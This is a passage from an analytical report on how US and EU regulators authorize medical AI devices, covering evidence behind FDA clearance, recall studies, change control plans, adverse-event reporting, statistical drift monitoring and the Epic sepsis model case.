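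Makers should set their performance criteria in advance and justify them clinically, which would make a standard 80% goal harder to defend. They should also report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, site and equipment. The FDA does not expect each subgroup to be large enough for a statistically firm conclusion unless the maker makes a claim about it. That keeps studies affordable, but a summary could list a dozen subgroup results with intervals as wide as the one for the 20 women above.

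The agency also distinguishes between testing the software alone and testing it with its users. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is typically a reader study, in which doctors read the same cases with and without the tool. This part of the guidance bears most directly on automation bias, since a tool that works well alone can still make its users perform worse.

The public summary should describe the device and its testing in enough detail for users to understand the decision. One optional format is a model card, a short standardized description of a model's characteristics, performance and limitations. The FDA also encourages makers to plan how they will monitor the device after sale, although a 510(k) generally does not require such a plan. For changes to the model, it refers makers to separate guidance on predetermined change control plans, which allow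 listed changes without a new submission.

The guidance is still a draft, and the FDA marks it as not for implementation. Finalizing it was a second-tier priority for fiscal 2026. It is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Two major trade associations have objected that the draft partly repeats existing guidance, according to *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025). Like other FDA guidance, the final version will not be binding. But reviewers decide whether to put an application on hold, so a company that follows the guidance can expect fewer surprises.

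### Research on the evidence

Fewer than 2% of cleared AI devices had support from randomized trials, according to The Regulatory Review. It also cites a 2025 analysis in which most 510(k) summaries lacked details on study design, sample size and patient demographics. The missing details are more troubling, because a triage tool may not need a randomized trial, but a hospital cannot judge whether a test applies to its own patients without knowing who the test patients were. The FDA may have seen information that the summaries omit, but buyers cannot see it there.

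In a 2025 research letter in JAMA Health Forum, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues examined whether weak evidence leads to problems after clearance. They matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) in 182 events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events. Seventy-nine events (43.4%) occurred within 12 months of clearance, which the researchers describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

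That last figure is a share of recall events, not of devices, and one device can account for many events. Only about 3.4% of the devices had any recall in their first year. The comparison with other devices is also shaky. Many AI devices have not been on sale long enough to have late recalls, and this alone makes early ones a larger share of the total. Lee and colleagues acknowledge limited follow-up for devices cleared after 2022.

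They also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. For devices from publicly traded companies, the odds were 5.9 times as high. They suggest that investor pressure for faster launches may explain the second result. Larger companies may also sell more units and have better systems for noticing faults, and either would lead to more recalls even if their products were no worse.

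The link between missing validation and recalls is plausible but does not establish cause. The FDA's list includes whole scanners and laboratory machines that contain some AI, and their makers may report no clinical study because the AI is a minor part. These machines can be recalled for reasons unrelated to the AI. Lee and colleagues counted 14 recalls for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical ones. A health department spokesperson said it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, according to Healthcare Brew (2025), but the department did not point to a specific error.

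Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices and also found that missing information about clinical studies was associated with a higher chance of recall. Both groups studied FDA-authorized AI devices from much the same period, so their samples must overlap heavily, and the second result is only partly independent of the first. Ren and Caiani estimated that devices with use-related problems had more than three times the recall risk, but the interval, 0.97 to 10.71, includes the possibility of no effect.

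### Is clearance enough?

Clearance is a reasonable tradeoff for many of these products. Aidoc's tool does not remove any scan from the queue or move it down the list. If it misses an aneurysm, the specialist should still read the scan as usual, and the patient is about as well off as they would have been without the software. A randomized trial of such a tool would need a very large number of patients, because few scans show an aneurysm and few aneurysms burst while a scan waits. By the time the trial ended, the maker would probably have replaced the tested version.

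Speed is another advantage. Aidoc's first tool for flagging bleeding in the brain took 142 days to clear in 2018, according to Innolitics. If every improvement needed premarket approval, small companies could not afford it, and hospitals would use older models for longer. Lee and colleagues estimate that 91.8% of devices had no recall within five years, which also gives this defense some support. Recalls are an imperfect measure, though, because a model can perform poorly at one hospital without anyone noticing or reporting it.

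Some companies think even the 510(k) is too slow. Harrison.ai, an Australian radiology company, called current policies "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. The company petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from the 510(k) when the maker met certain conditions, including a plan to monitor the software after sale. The radiologists' society RSNA objected that the exemption would admit entirely new products, not just small changes to existing ones.

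The FDA refused on April 1, 2026, and its reasons are the best available evidence that the review catches problems. Carey reports that the agency looked at every 510(k) it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put every one on hold at some point, partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results. Many of the makers already had clearance for a similar device. The FDA did not say how serious the deficiencies were, and some may have been missing paperwork. But if experienced companies regularly submit flawed tests, letting them judge their own tests would be risky.

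The agency also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice when a device got worse. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell without a biopsy whether the software has flagged a real cancer. This weakens the low-risk defense for a large part of the market. The defense is sound for software that only reorders a queue, provided radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully and promptly as before. The FDA also uses the 510(k) route to clear software that marks a lesion or scores how suspicious it looks, and there the defense is weaker because a wrong score can change the diagnosis.

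Lee and colleagues propose either requiring prospective evaluation, which follows patients as doctors use the device, or issuing clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. The second idea keeps the speed of the present system and suits higher-risk software better than a trial before sale would. But a hospital could lose an effective tool because its maker went bankrupt or decided the follow-up study was not worth the money.

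## Updating a device after clearance

Clearance covers the version of a device that the FDA reviewed. A maker that wants to change the device must first decide whether the change needs a new submission. A 510(k) device needs one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval, which generally need a new submission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. If the maker decides that a change to a 510(k) device is minor, it documents the change in its own records and goes ahead.

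This rule suits products that rarely change. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes a system that evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. But the maker of a machine-learning model can improve it whenever new data arrive. Retraining can alter the model's results for any patient, including those the old version handled correctly, so it is hard to call the change minor without testing the new version. Makers generally lock their models after authorization, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI that adapts over time.

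Getting a device cleared for use with new equipment can also be slow. Eyenuk's EyeArt, which screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, was cleared for two Canon cameras. To add a Topcon camera, Eyenuk filed a new 510(k), which was cleared in June 2023 after 226 days, according to Innolitics. The submission also covered a revised image quality check, so the camera may not account for the whole delay.

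### What a change control plan contains

A predetermined change control plan lists future changes to a device and is submitted along with it. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new submission. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a statutory basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a device must keep its intended use as it changes, and the FDA may set performance requirements for the changes. The agency issued final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 (FDA, 2025). The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts.

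The description of modifications lists each change and the performance the maker expects from it. The FDA wants a short list of specific, testable changes, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patient, accepting images from more machines, or improving results for a subgroup. The maker also states how often it will update the device and whether software or a person will release the updates. Different hospitals can receive different versions if the plan explains which local conditions justify them. This would help with the tailoring to each site that many alerting tools need.

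The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data and keep test cases separate, retrain the model, test the result, and release the update. It sets the acceptance criteria before the maker has any results. If a change fails them because of a fault in the change itself, the maker must record the failure and abandon the change.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, against the unmodified device. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is.

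The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the latest version, to guard against the gradual decline that can occur over a chain of predicates. The statute adds a similar protection. A company that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed. It cannot use a version the maker changed under the plan until the FDA clears that version through a later submission.

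A plan covers most of the six questions that separate a requirement from a principle. Departing from an authorized plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek to have it seized. Reporting is weaker. The maker keeps the test results in its own files, and the FDA does not intend to re-review the changes when it next reviews the device. This is a concern because the agency found deficiencies in every submission it examined when it refused to exempt radiology software from the 510(k). Agreeing on the test beforehand removes some of the risk, but it does not ensure that the maker runs the test properly.

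Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has already had an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original device when tested on patients who were not in the training data. The maker also had to show that the update did not perform meaningfully worse than the previous version in any subgroup.

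The guidance is not binding, but parts of it are now mandatory for one type of device. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) created a class for radiology software that takes measurements from images and has a change control plan. The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, requires makers to document their planned changes and publish a version history with a summary of current performance.

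### A new camera for an eye-screening device

Suppose a company sells software similar to EyeArt that is cleared for one tabletop camera, and has a plan that lets it add other cameras. The plan below is invented but borrows some details from EyeArt.

The plan covers tabletop cameras that meet EyeArt's specifications by taking 45-degree photographs of at least 1.69 megapixels. A handheld camera would need a new submission. The FDA gives the example of a skin-lesion tool whose plan covers smartphones and tablets above a minimum specification but not a heat-sensing camera. Adding a camera also changes the device's indications for use, the official statement of what the device is for and how to use it. That statement names the permitted cameras for EyeArt and, according to its FDA clearance, for a competitor, AEYE-DS. The FDA generally wants plans to leave the indications unchanged but may accept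 the addition of a compatible device.

**Data.** The company recruits 1,000 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, at six clinics that supplied no training data. Staff photograph everyone with both cameras on the same day. Graders at an independent reading center use more detailed photographs to decide who has the disease, without seeing the software's results, and find it in 200 people. The study counts each person once, not each eye, because a patient's two eyes tend to be alike. The rules for retinal software, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, forbid treating samples from the same patient as independent without justification.

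An unreadable photograph of a patient with the disease counts as a miss. In EyeArt's study, counting eyes without a usable result as misses lowers sensitivity with the Topcon camera from 94.4% to 91.9%.

**Threshold.** The 95% confidence interval must rule out a loss of more than five percentage points in sensitivity compared with the old camera. The same limit applies to specificity. Let *n* be the number of patients with the disease, *b* the number the software detects only with the old camera, and *c* the number it detects only with the new one:

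lower limit of the difference = (c − b)/n − 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

| Result among 200 patients with the disease | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected with the old camera | 190 (95%) | 190 (95%) |
| Detected with the new camera | 188 (94%) | 184 (92%) |
| Detected only with the old camera | 7 | 10 |
| Detected only with the new camera | 5 | 4 |
| Difference in sensitivity | −1.0 points | −3.0 points |
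| Lower limit of the difference | −4.4 points | −6.6 points |
| May the company add the camera? | Yes, if specificity also passes | No |

In Study B, the company cannot rule out a 6.6-point loss in sensitivity, even though a sensitivity of 92% looks good on its own. If the plan allows it, the company can retrain the model on photographs from the new camera and test it on new patients. Reusing the same test patients would let the company tune the model to them.

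EyeArt's actual study had 171 participants, which would probably be too few to pass this test even if the two cameras were equally good. A wider margin would make the study much cheaper, so the FDA's most important decision in authorizing such a plan is how large a loss to tolerate.

**Rollback.** In each quarter after the update, the reading center checks 300 randomly chosen patients screened with the new camera, of whom about 60 should have the disease. If the software missed eight or more, the company withdraws support for the camera at every clinic within two working days. If the software's true sensitivity is 95%, it would miss that many by chance in about 1% of quarters. If sensitivity had fallen to 85%, each quarterly check would have about a 70% chance of catching the drop. After a rollback, graders re-read the photographs of everyone the software had cleared using that camera, and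 clinics call back the patients it missed. The FDA asks makers only whether they will have criteria for a rollback, so a real plan could be much vaguer.

**What users are told.** Before the update, the company sends each clinic a notice with the camera's name, the version number, the software's sensitivity and specificity with each camera, a description of the people tested, and instructions for taking photographs. The company adds the same information to the device's labeling, and every result shows the version that produced it. A rollback notice lists the affected dates. The labeling does not mention cameras the current version does not yet support, because the FDA considers that misleading.

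### How many devices have a plan

Few companies use these plans. In the research letter *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found them in 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA authorized the first device with a plan in the third quarter of 2023.

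Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 of 168 AI devices from 2024 (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data through April 2026, found only 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. That leaves at most 12 for 2024, fewer than the 15 in the first study, so the two studies must have counted differently. Part of the reason may be inconsistent FDA records, since the preprint's researchers had to resolve conflicts between the agency's database and its summaries of individual devices for nine of the 34. By any of these counts, the great majority of AI devices have no plan.

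According to the preprint, most of the planned changes involve retraining on new data, adding compatibility with more equipment, or improving the algorithm. Dabek and colleagues found that 90% of the public summaries listed the changes, 83% described the protocol and 72% reported an impact assessment. Of the devices with a plan for notifying users, 70% relied on changes to the labeling or instructions, which busy clinicians may not reread, and 30% on direct correspondence.

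Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. Timing explains some of the low uptake, since the final guidance appeared only near the end of 2024, and the preprint shows radiology plans becoming more common afterwards. Eye screening looks like a natural use for a plan, because the disease stays the same when cameras change. Yet the FDA cleared another screening product, iPredict-DR, without a plan in July 2026, according to its database. Makers may also find that a plan saves too little work. The Bipartisan Policy Center says they still have limited ability to update models without new submissions. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission.

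### What a plan cannot handle

A plan cannot give a device a new intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that detects when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new model can also predict instability before it starts. The company needs a new submission to claim this, because its protocol contains no test of predictions. This limit seems right, even though it delays a useful feature. A false prediction could lead staff to treat a stable patient, and neither the company nor the FDA has assessed that risk.

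Even within the intended use, a plan covers only changes that the maker could foresee when it applied. Foreseeing them is often impossible for innovative products, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on the European Union's plan to adopt the same mechanism. The FDA will consider plans for models that update themselves, but it suggests limits on how much those models can change.

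Drift is harder to handle, because a plan governs changes to the device and drift can happen without any. If the clinics in the example start screening older patients, more of whom have cataracts, the photographs will be cloudier and the software may miss more disease. The company has changed nothing, so its protocol for testing changes does not apply. A plan can make drift a trigger for retraining, but only a maker that looks for drift will find it, and monitoring is not mandatory for most AI devices. The preprint found no predefined drift triggers in the public summaries of radiology plans, though the full plans may contain some. According to *AEGIS*, makers do not have to report gradual decline to the FDA either. Methods for detecting it exist, but a change control plan does not require makers to use them.

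The maker has even less control when the model belongs to another company. For example, the maker of a product that drafts radiology reports might rent a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other products are built, from a supplier. If the supplier replaces the model, the product changes without its maker choosing the change. The maker cannot list the supplier's changes in advance or describe the data behind them, so it cannot write much of the protocol. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan does not permit unrestricted replacement of the model. The new version would probably need its own submission, and patients might be affected before that happens.

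No device on the FDA's list uses generative AI yet, so updating such devices is a problem for future products. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that makers must retest a device when its design changes, whereas generative AI may change continuously or drift without any distinct modification. She thinks change control plans could help. For that to work, the model's supplier would have to keep the old version running while the maker tested the new one. Otherwise the maker would have nothing to roll back to and might have to take its product off the market. The FDA is also considering master files, through which a supplier could give the agency confidential information about its model.

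## Detecting failures once a device is in use

Most makers of AI devices are not required to look for drift, so the FDA learns about failures mainly from reports of individual accidents and malfunctions. It first developed this reporting system for physical products such as stents and hip implants.

### Who must report what

Manufacturers have the broadest reporting duty. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer has 30 days to tell the agency once it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same fault would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone next time. The deadline is five working days when the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

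Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient centers must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if they suspect a device played a part in it. They normally report a serious injury only to the manufacturer. They do not have to report malfunctions, although their staff may do so voluntarily. These rules do not cover doctors' offices.

The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year (*MDR Data Files*). Since 1999 it has published them in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. In March 2026 it launched a single platform for reports on all the products it regulates, and planned to add device reports by the end of May. Morgan Lewis expects the new platform to make device reports easier to search and compare, but notes that companies' reporting duties have not changed (*Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026).

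After a report, the manufacturer investigates, and if it finds a defect it usually recalls the device voluntarily. A software recall often means sending out a corrected version or a warning while the product stays in use. If a company will not recall a defective or risky device, the FDA can order it to (RAPS, *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*).

Even for ordinary devices, the reports are poor. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in The BMJ of summary reports, in which a maker covers many events at once. The FDA announced in 2019 that it was ending its old summary program, but it kept granting unpublished exemptions. Of the summary reports, 57% identified no problem with the device or its use, and 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. Many AI devices also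 qualify for a separate, public program of quarterly malfunction summaries, including 552 of the 903 that Ren and Caiani studied.

### A broken pump and a weaker model

Suppose an infusion pump delivers ten times the dose a nurse set. The patient reacts within minutes, the nurse sees the reading, and an engineer can take the pump apart. The hospital and the maker can complete every part of a report because the failure involves one patient, one date and one faulty machine.

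Suppose a hospital replaces its mammography scanners and its cancer-detection software becomes less accurate on the new images. The hospital screens 20,000 women a year, of whom 100 have cancer. The software used to mark 90 of those cancers and now marks 85. The five additional misses look like the ten it already made, so nobody can tell which women the change affected. Radiologists will find some of the cancers the software misses. The rest may be diagnosed a year or two later, perhaps at another clinic whose doctors do not know that software was involved. A doctor who does know still has little reason to file a report, since nobody expects the software to find every cancer.

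If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the model may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that this kind of error can be detected only in a group of patients, for example when a model gives 100 people an 80% chance and only 30 of them have the disease.

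The reporting rule does well on the six-question test. It specifies who must report, which events, how soon and to whom, and a company that ignores it breaks the law. But it would still miss the five women with cancer, because it applies only to harm or danger in a single case.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices with the MAUDE database and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app accounted for 594 of them. The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, which is hard to reconcile with its table. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only 5.2% of the devices cleared by July 2023 had any reports.

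Many of the reports lack basic facts. None included the location of the event, and 73% omitted whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. These gaps matter more for AI because its accuracy depends on where and by whom it is used. The categories the reports are filed under are also unreliable. Both reports filed as deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but their families did not attribute the deaths to the device. HeartFlow, which analyzes heart scans, reported an injury to a patient with serious chest pain who had received a false negative result, then traced the error to one of its human analysts.

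The number of reports is a poor measure of risk, because MAUDE does not record how often people use each device. A company may have many reports because it is conscientious about reporting problems. One hospital monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Ren and Caiani found no matching entry in either MAUDE or the safety notices of 18 European countries for 22 of the 43 recalled devices in their sample. They matched devices by name and may have missed some entries, but many recalls appear to begin with something other than a public report, such as a company's own testing.

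Babic and colleagues single out two kinds of drift that no one can report as an adverse event. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, and in concept drift, the relationship between the patients' data and the disease changes. They propose that makers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. This would be a small burden, but they concede that the maker often does not know that a hospital's patients have changed. The hospital has that information but has no duty to report it.

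### A surgical navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its seller, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a February Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, compared reports about the device from before and after the change. The device was on the market for about three years without AI, with reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people had been injured by November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients who suffered strokes have sued.

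The reports went from fewer than three a year to about 25. If the software was no worse than before, surgeons must have used it roughly nine times as often, or people must have become much more willing to report problems. Either is possible, since new features attract buyers and lawsuits make people more aware of problems. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. The reports are not enough to determine whether the AI was at fault. An investigator would also need the number of operations with each software version, and a record of whether the AI feature was on and what it displayed.

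Reuters also found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of these reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern cables, batteries or user error. At least 16 reports said that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed one.

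### Why accuracy is hard to measure in routine use

The alternative to waiting for reports is to measure a tool's accuracy continuously. That requires knowing whether each patient actually had the condition, which often becomes clear late or never. A biopsy may confirm a cancer within weeks of an alert, but a missed cancer can take years to appear. Hospitals also investigate flagged patients much more thoroughly than others. If staff tested only flagged patients, every case they found would be one the tool had caught, and its sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

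Treatment causes a second problem, because a useful alert can prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a sepsis tool flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors give antibiotics early, and eight of the 20 never become ill enough to count as cases. The records then show 12 correct alerts instead of 20, so successful treatment makes the tool look less accurate.

Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Researchers commonly identify sepsis from signs of organ failure plus a doctor's orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help a doubtful case qualify as sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) that this may have inflated their results, although sepsis rates did not rise at their hospitals after the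 new model was introduced.

A hospital can avoid both distortions by running a tool silently before launch, so that it scores patients but shows staff nothing. After launch, the hospital could withhold alerts for a few randomly chosen patients, but those patients might lose a useful warning. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run the old and new models silently side by side, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

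### How many cases it takes

Suppose a tool's sensitivity was 90% and a hospital wants to know whether it has fallen to 80%. The hospital finds *n* patients who have the condition and counts how many the tool flagged. If the true sensitivity is *p*, the measured sensitivity varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.3/√n at 90% and 0.4/√n at 80%.

The hospital raises an alarm if the measured sensitivity is below some line. For a false alarm to happen only 5% of the time, the line must be 1.645 standard deviations below 90%:

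line = 0.9 − 1.645 × 0.3/√n

To catch a real fall 80% of the time, the same line must be 0.842 standard deviations above 80%:

line = 0.8 + 0.842 × 0.4/√n

Setting the two equal gives

√n = (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 8.3, so n ≈ 69

The hospital needs about 69 confirmed cases. If 2% of patients have the condition, it must fully check about 3,450 patients, including those the tool did not flag, because the missed cases are among them. The normal approximation is slightly optimistic at this sample size. By an exact calculation, an alarm set at 12 or more misses out of 69 would go off about 4% of the time if sensitivity had not fallen, and would catch the fall about 75% of the time.

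Smaller falls are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, as in the mammography example, takes about 253 cases. That hospital sees 100 cancers a year, so it would need two and a half years of complete follow-up, and it might change scanners again in that time.

Checking only a sample of the unflagged patients saves work but gives an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. With the 3,450 patients above and a tool with 90% specificity, a random 500 of the unflagged would include about one missed case if sensitivity were 90% and about two if it were 80%, which is too small a difference to tell the two apart. A manufacturer could instead pool cases from all its customers and reach 69 cases quickly. Pooling would work for a fault that affects every hospital, such as a bad update, but it could miss a serious decline at one hospital because the results are averaged across all of them.

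### Control charts and patient groups

Factories have long used control charts to detect changes in a process. The simplest chart plots a figure each month and draws limits three standard deviations on either side of its usual value. If a tool normally flags 10% of a hospital's 2,000 monthly admissions, the limits are about 8% and 12%, and staff should investigate a month at 13%. Staff can spot a problem early because they don't have to wait for diagnoses. But a flu season may push the rate outside the limits when the tool has no fault, and a tool can miss more cases while its alert rate stays the same.

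The same chart tracks sensitivity poorly when cases are few. With ten confirmed cases a month and a usual sensitivity of 90%, the chart's lower limit is about 62%. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the chart would have only a 12% chance of showing the drop in any given month.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart does better by adding up small shortfalls. To look for a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, it adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, to a running score for each missed case. It subtracts 0.12, the absolute value of ln(0.8/0.9), for each detected case, so about six detections offset one miss. The score never goes below zero. At 90% sensitivity it tends to return to zero, while at 80% it rises by an average of about 0.44 for every ten cases until it reaches a preset alarm level. The hospital still has to confirm the diagnosis in every case.

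An overall figure can also hide harm to one group. If a group makes up 15% of cases and the tool's sensitivity for that group falls from 90% to 70%, overall sensitivity falls only to 87%. To detect even a ten-point fall within the group, the hospital needs 69 cases from that group alone. At 2% prevalence, that means checking about 23,000 patients if it does not select them by group. Testing ten separate groups, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, also creates a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering that rate requires even more cases.

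### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83%. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so random scores would give an AUC of 50%.

In 2021 Wong, Singh and colleagues published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019, and measured an AUC of 63%. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis (67%). Only 12% of its alerts were correct. An alert could most help patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and the model flagged only 183 of them.

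The two figures differ mainly because the researchers and Epic defined sepsis differently. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. "In essence, they developed the model to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians," Singh says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's, and removed scores from patients whom the model flagged after clinicians had acted. Singh did not accuse Epic of an analytical mistake, but hospitals could learn little from Epic's figure about whether the tool would find sepsis before their staff did, which was why they were buying it.

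Later research confirmed this weakness. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* summarizes a study in which the model's AUC was 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 47%, no better than chance, for predictions made before the first signs of treatment. Another team compared nine hospitals and found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

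Epic replaced the model in August 2022. It had started work on the new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, so the study cannot have been the only reason for the change. The company also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Wong and colleagues (2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. Each system had first adjusted the new version to its own past patients. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

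| Measure, range across the four health systems | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 65% to 84% | 82% to 92% |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The score at which the second version caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. The results exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of all cases there. The share of correct alerts depends on how they are counted. If each score counts as a separate prediction about the next four hours, only 2% to 4% of the high scores were correct. The study did not examine whether the model saves lives.

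As of August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organizations still used the first, three years after Epic released a better one and four years after the Michigan study. Researchers with access to hospital records discovered the first version's weaknesses, but their findings did not oblige any hospital to stop using it.

### The FDA's request for comment

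On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, including "strategies for identifying and managing performance drift" (quoted in Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the other topics, such as performance metrics, data sources and the events that should trigger a reassessment. The request followed a November 2024 meeting of the agency's digital health advisers, and comments closed on December 1, 2025.

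The FDA said when it made the request that it was setting no new expectations, and the request has not so far led to a general duty to monitor. The agency has not finalized its January 2025 draft guidance, and it has lost staff who could help with monitoring. Its imaging and software laboratory, whose scientists checked whether models deteriorated over time, had about 40 AI specialists in early 2025 and lost about 15 to layoffs and departures, according to Reuters. The health department says it is trying to expand its capacity in this area.

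A general duty to monitor would be expensive, as the sample sizes above suggest. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a Paragon Health Institute paper, Coleman (2025) argues that hospitals will not monitor devices if doing so burdens staff too much. Coleman would rely on existing safety processes for most devices and add special monitoring only where an AI's output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. Focusing on the riskiest tools makes sense, but which tools qualify depends heavily on what "unpredictable" means. Epic's first sepsis model was a fixed formula that always gave the same score for the same data, yet its accuracy varied widely between hospitals. A regulator who looked only at the software would have had no reason to require special monitoring.

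## How the European Union and the United Kingdom regulate medical AI

A company that wants to sell a medical device in the European Union puts a CE mark on it to declare that it meets EU law, rather than applying to a government agency. For most medical software, an outside organization must first check that claim. The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation.

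### Rule 11 and the notified bodies

The EU Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. Under Rule 11, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in IIb if such a decision could seriously harm a patient or lead to surgery, and in III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body's functions is in IIa or IIb, and all other software is in class I.

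The EU has no equivalent of the US exclusion for software that advises clinicians. The FDA declines to enforce device rules against a score for long-term heart risk, but in the EU the same score would normally be at least a class IIa device.

Makers of ordinary class I products certify themselves. From class IIa upward, a notified body must check the maker's quality system and technical files. Notified bodies are testing organizations, mostly private, that national governments authorize and supervise. The maker chooses and pays its notified body, which gives that body a commercial reason to please its customers. The FDA also charges fees, but companies cannot choose a different regulator for the US market.

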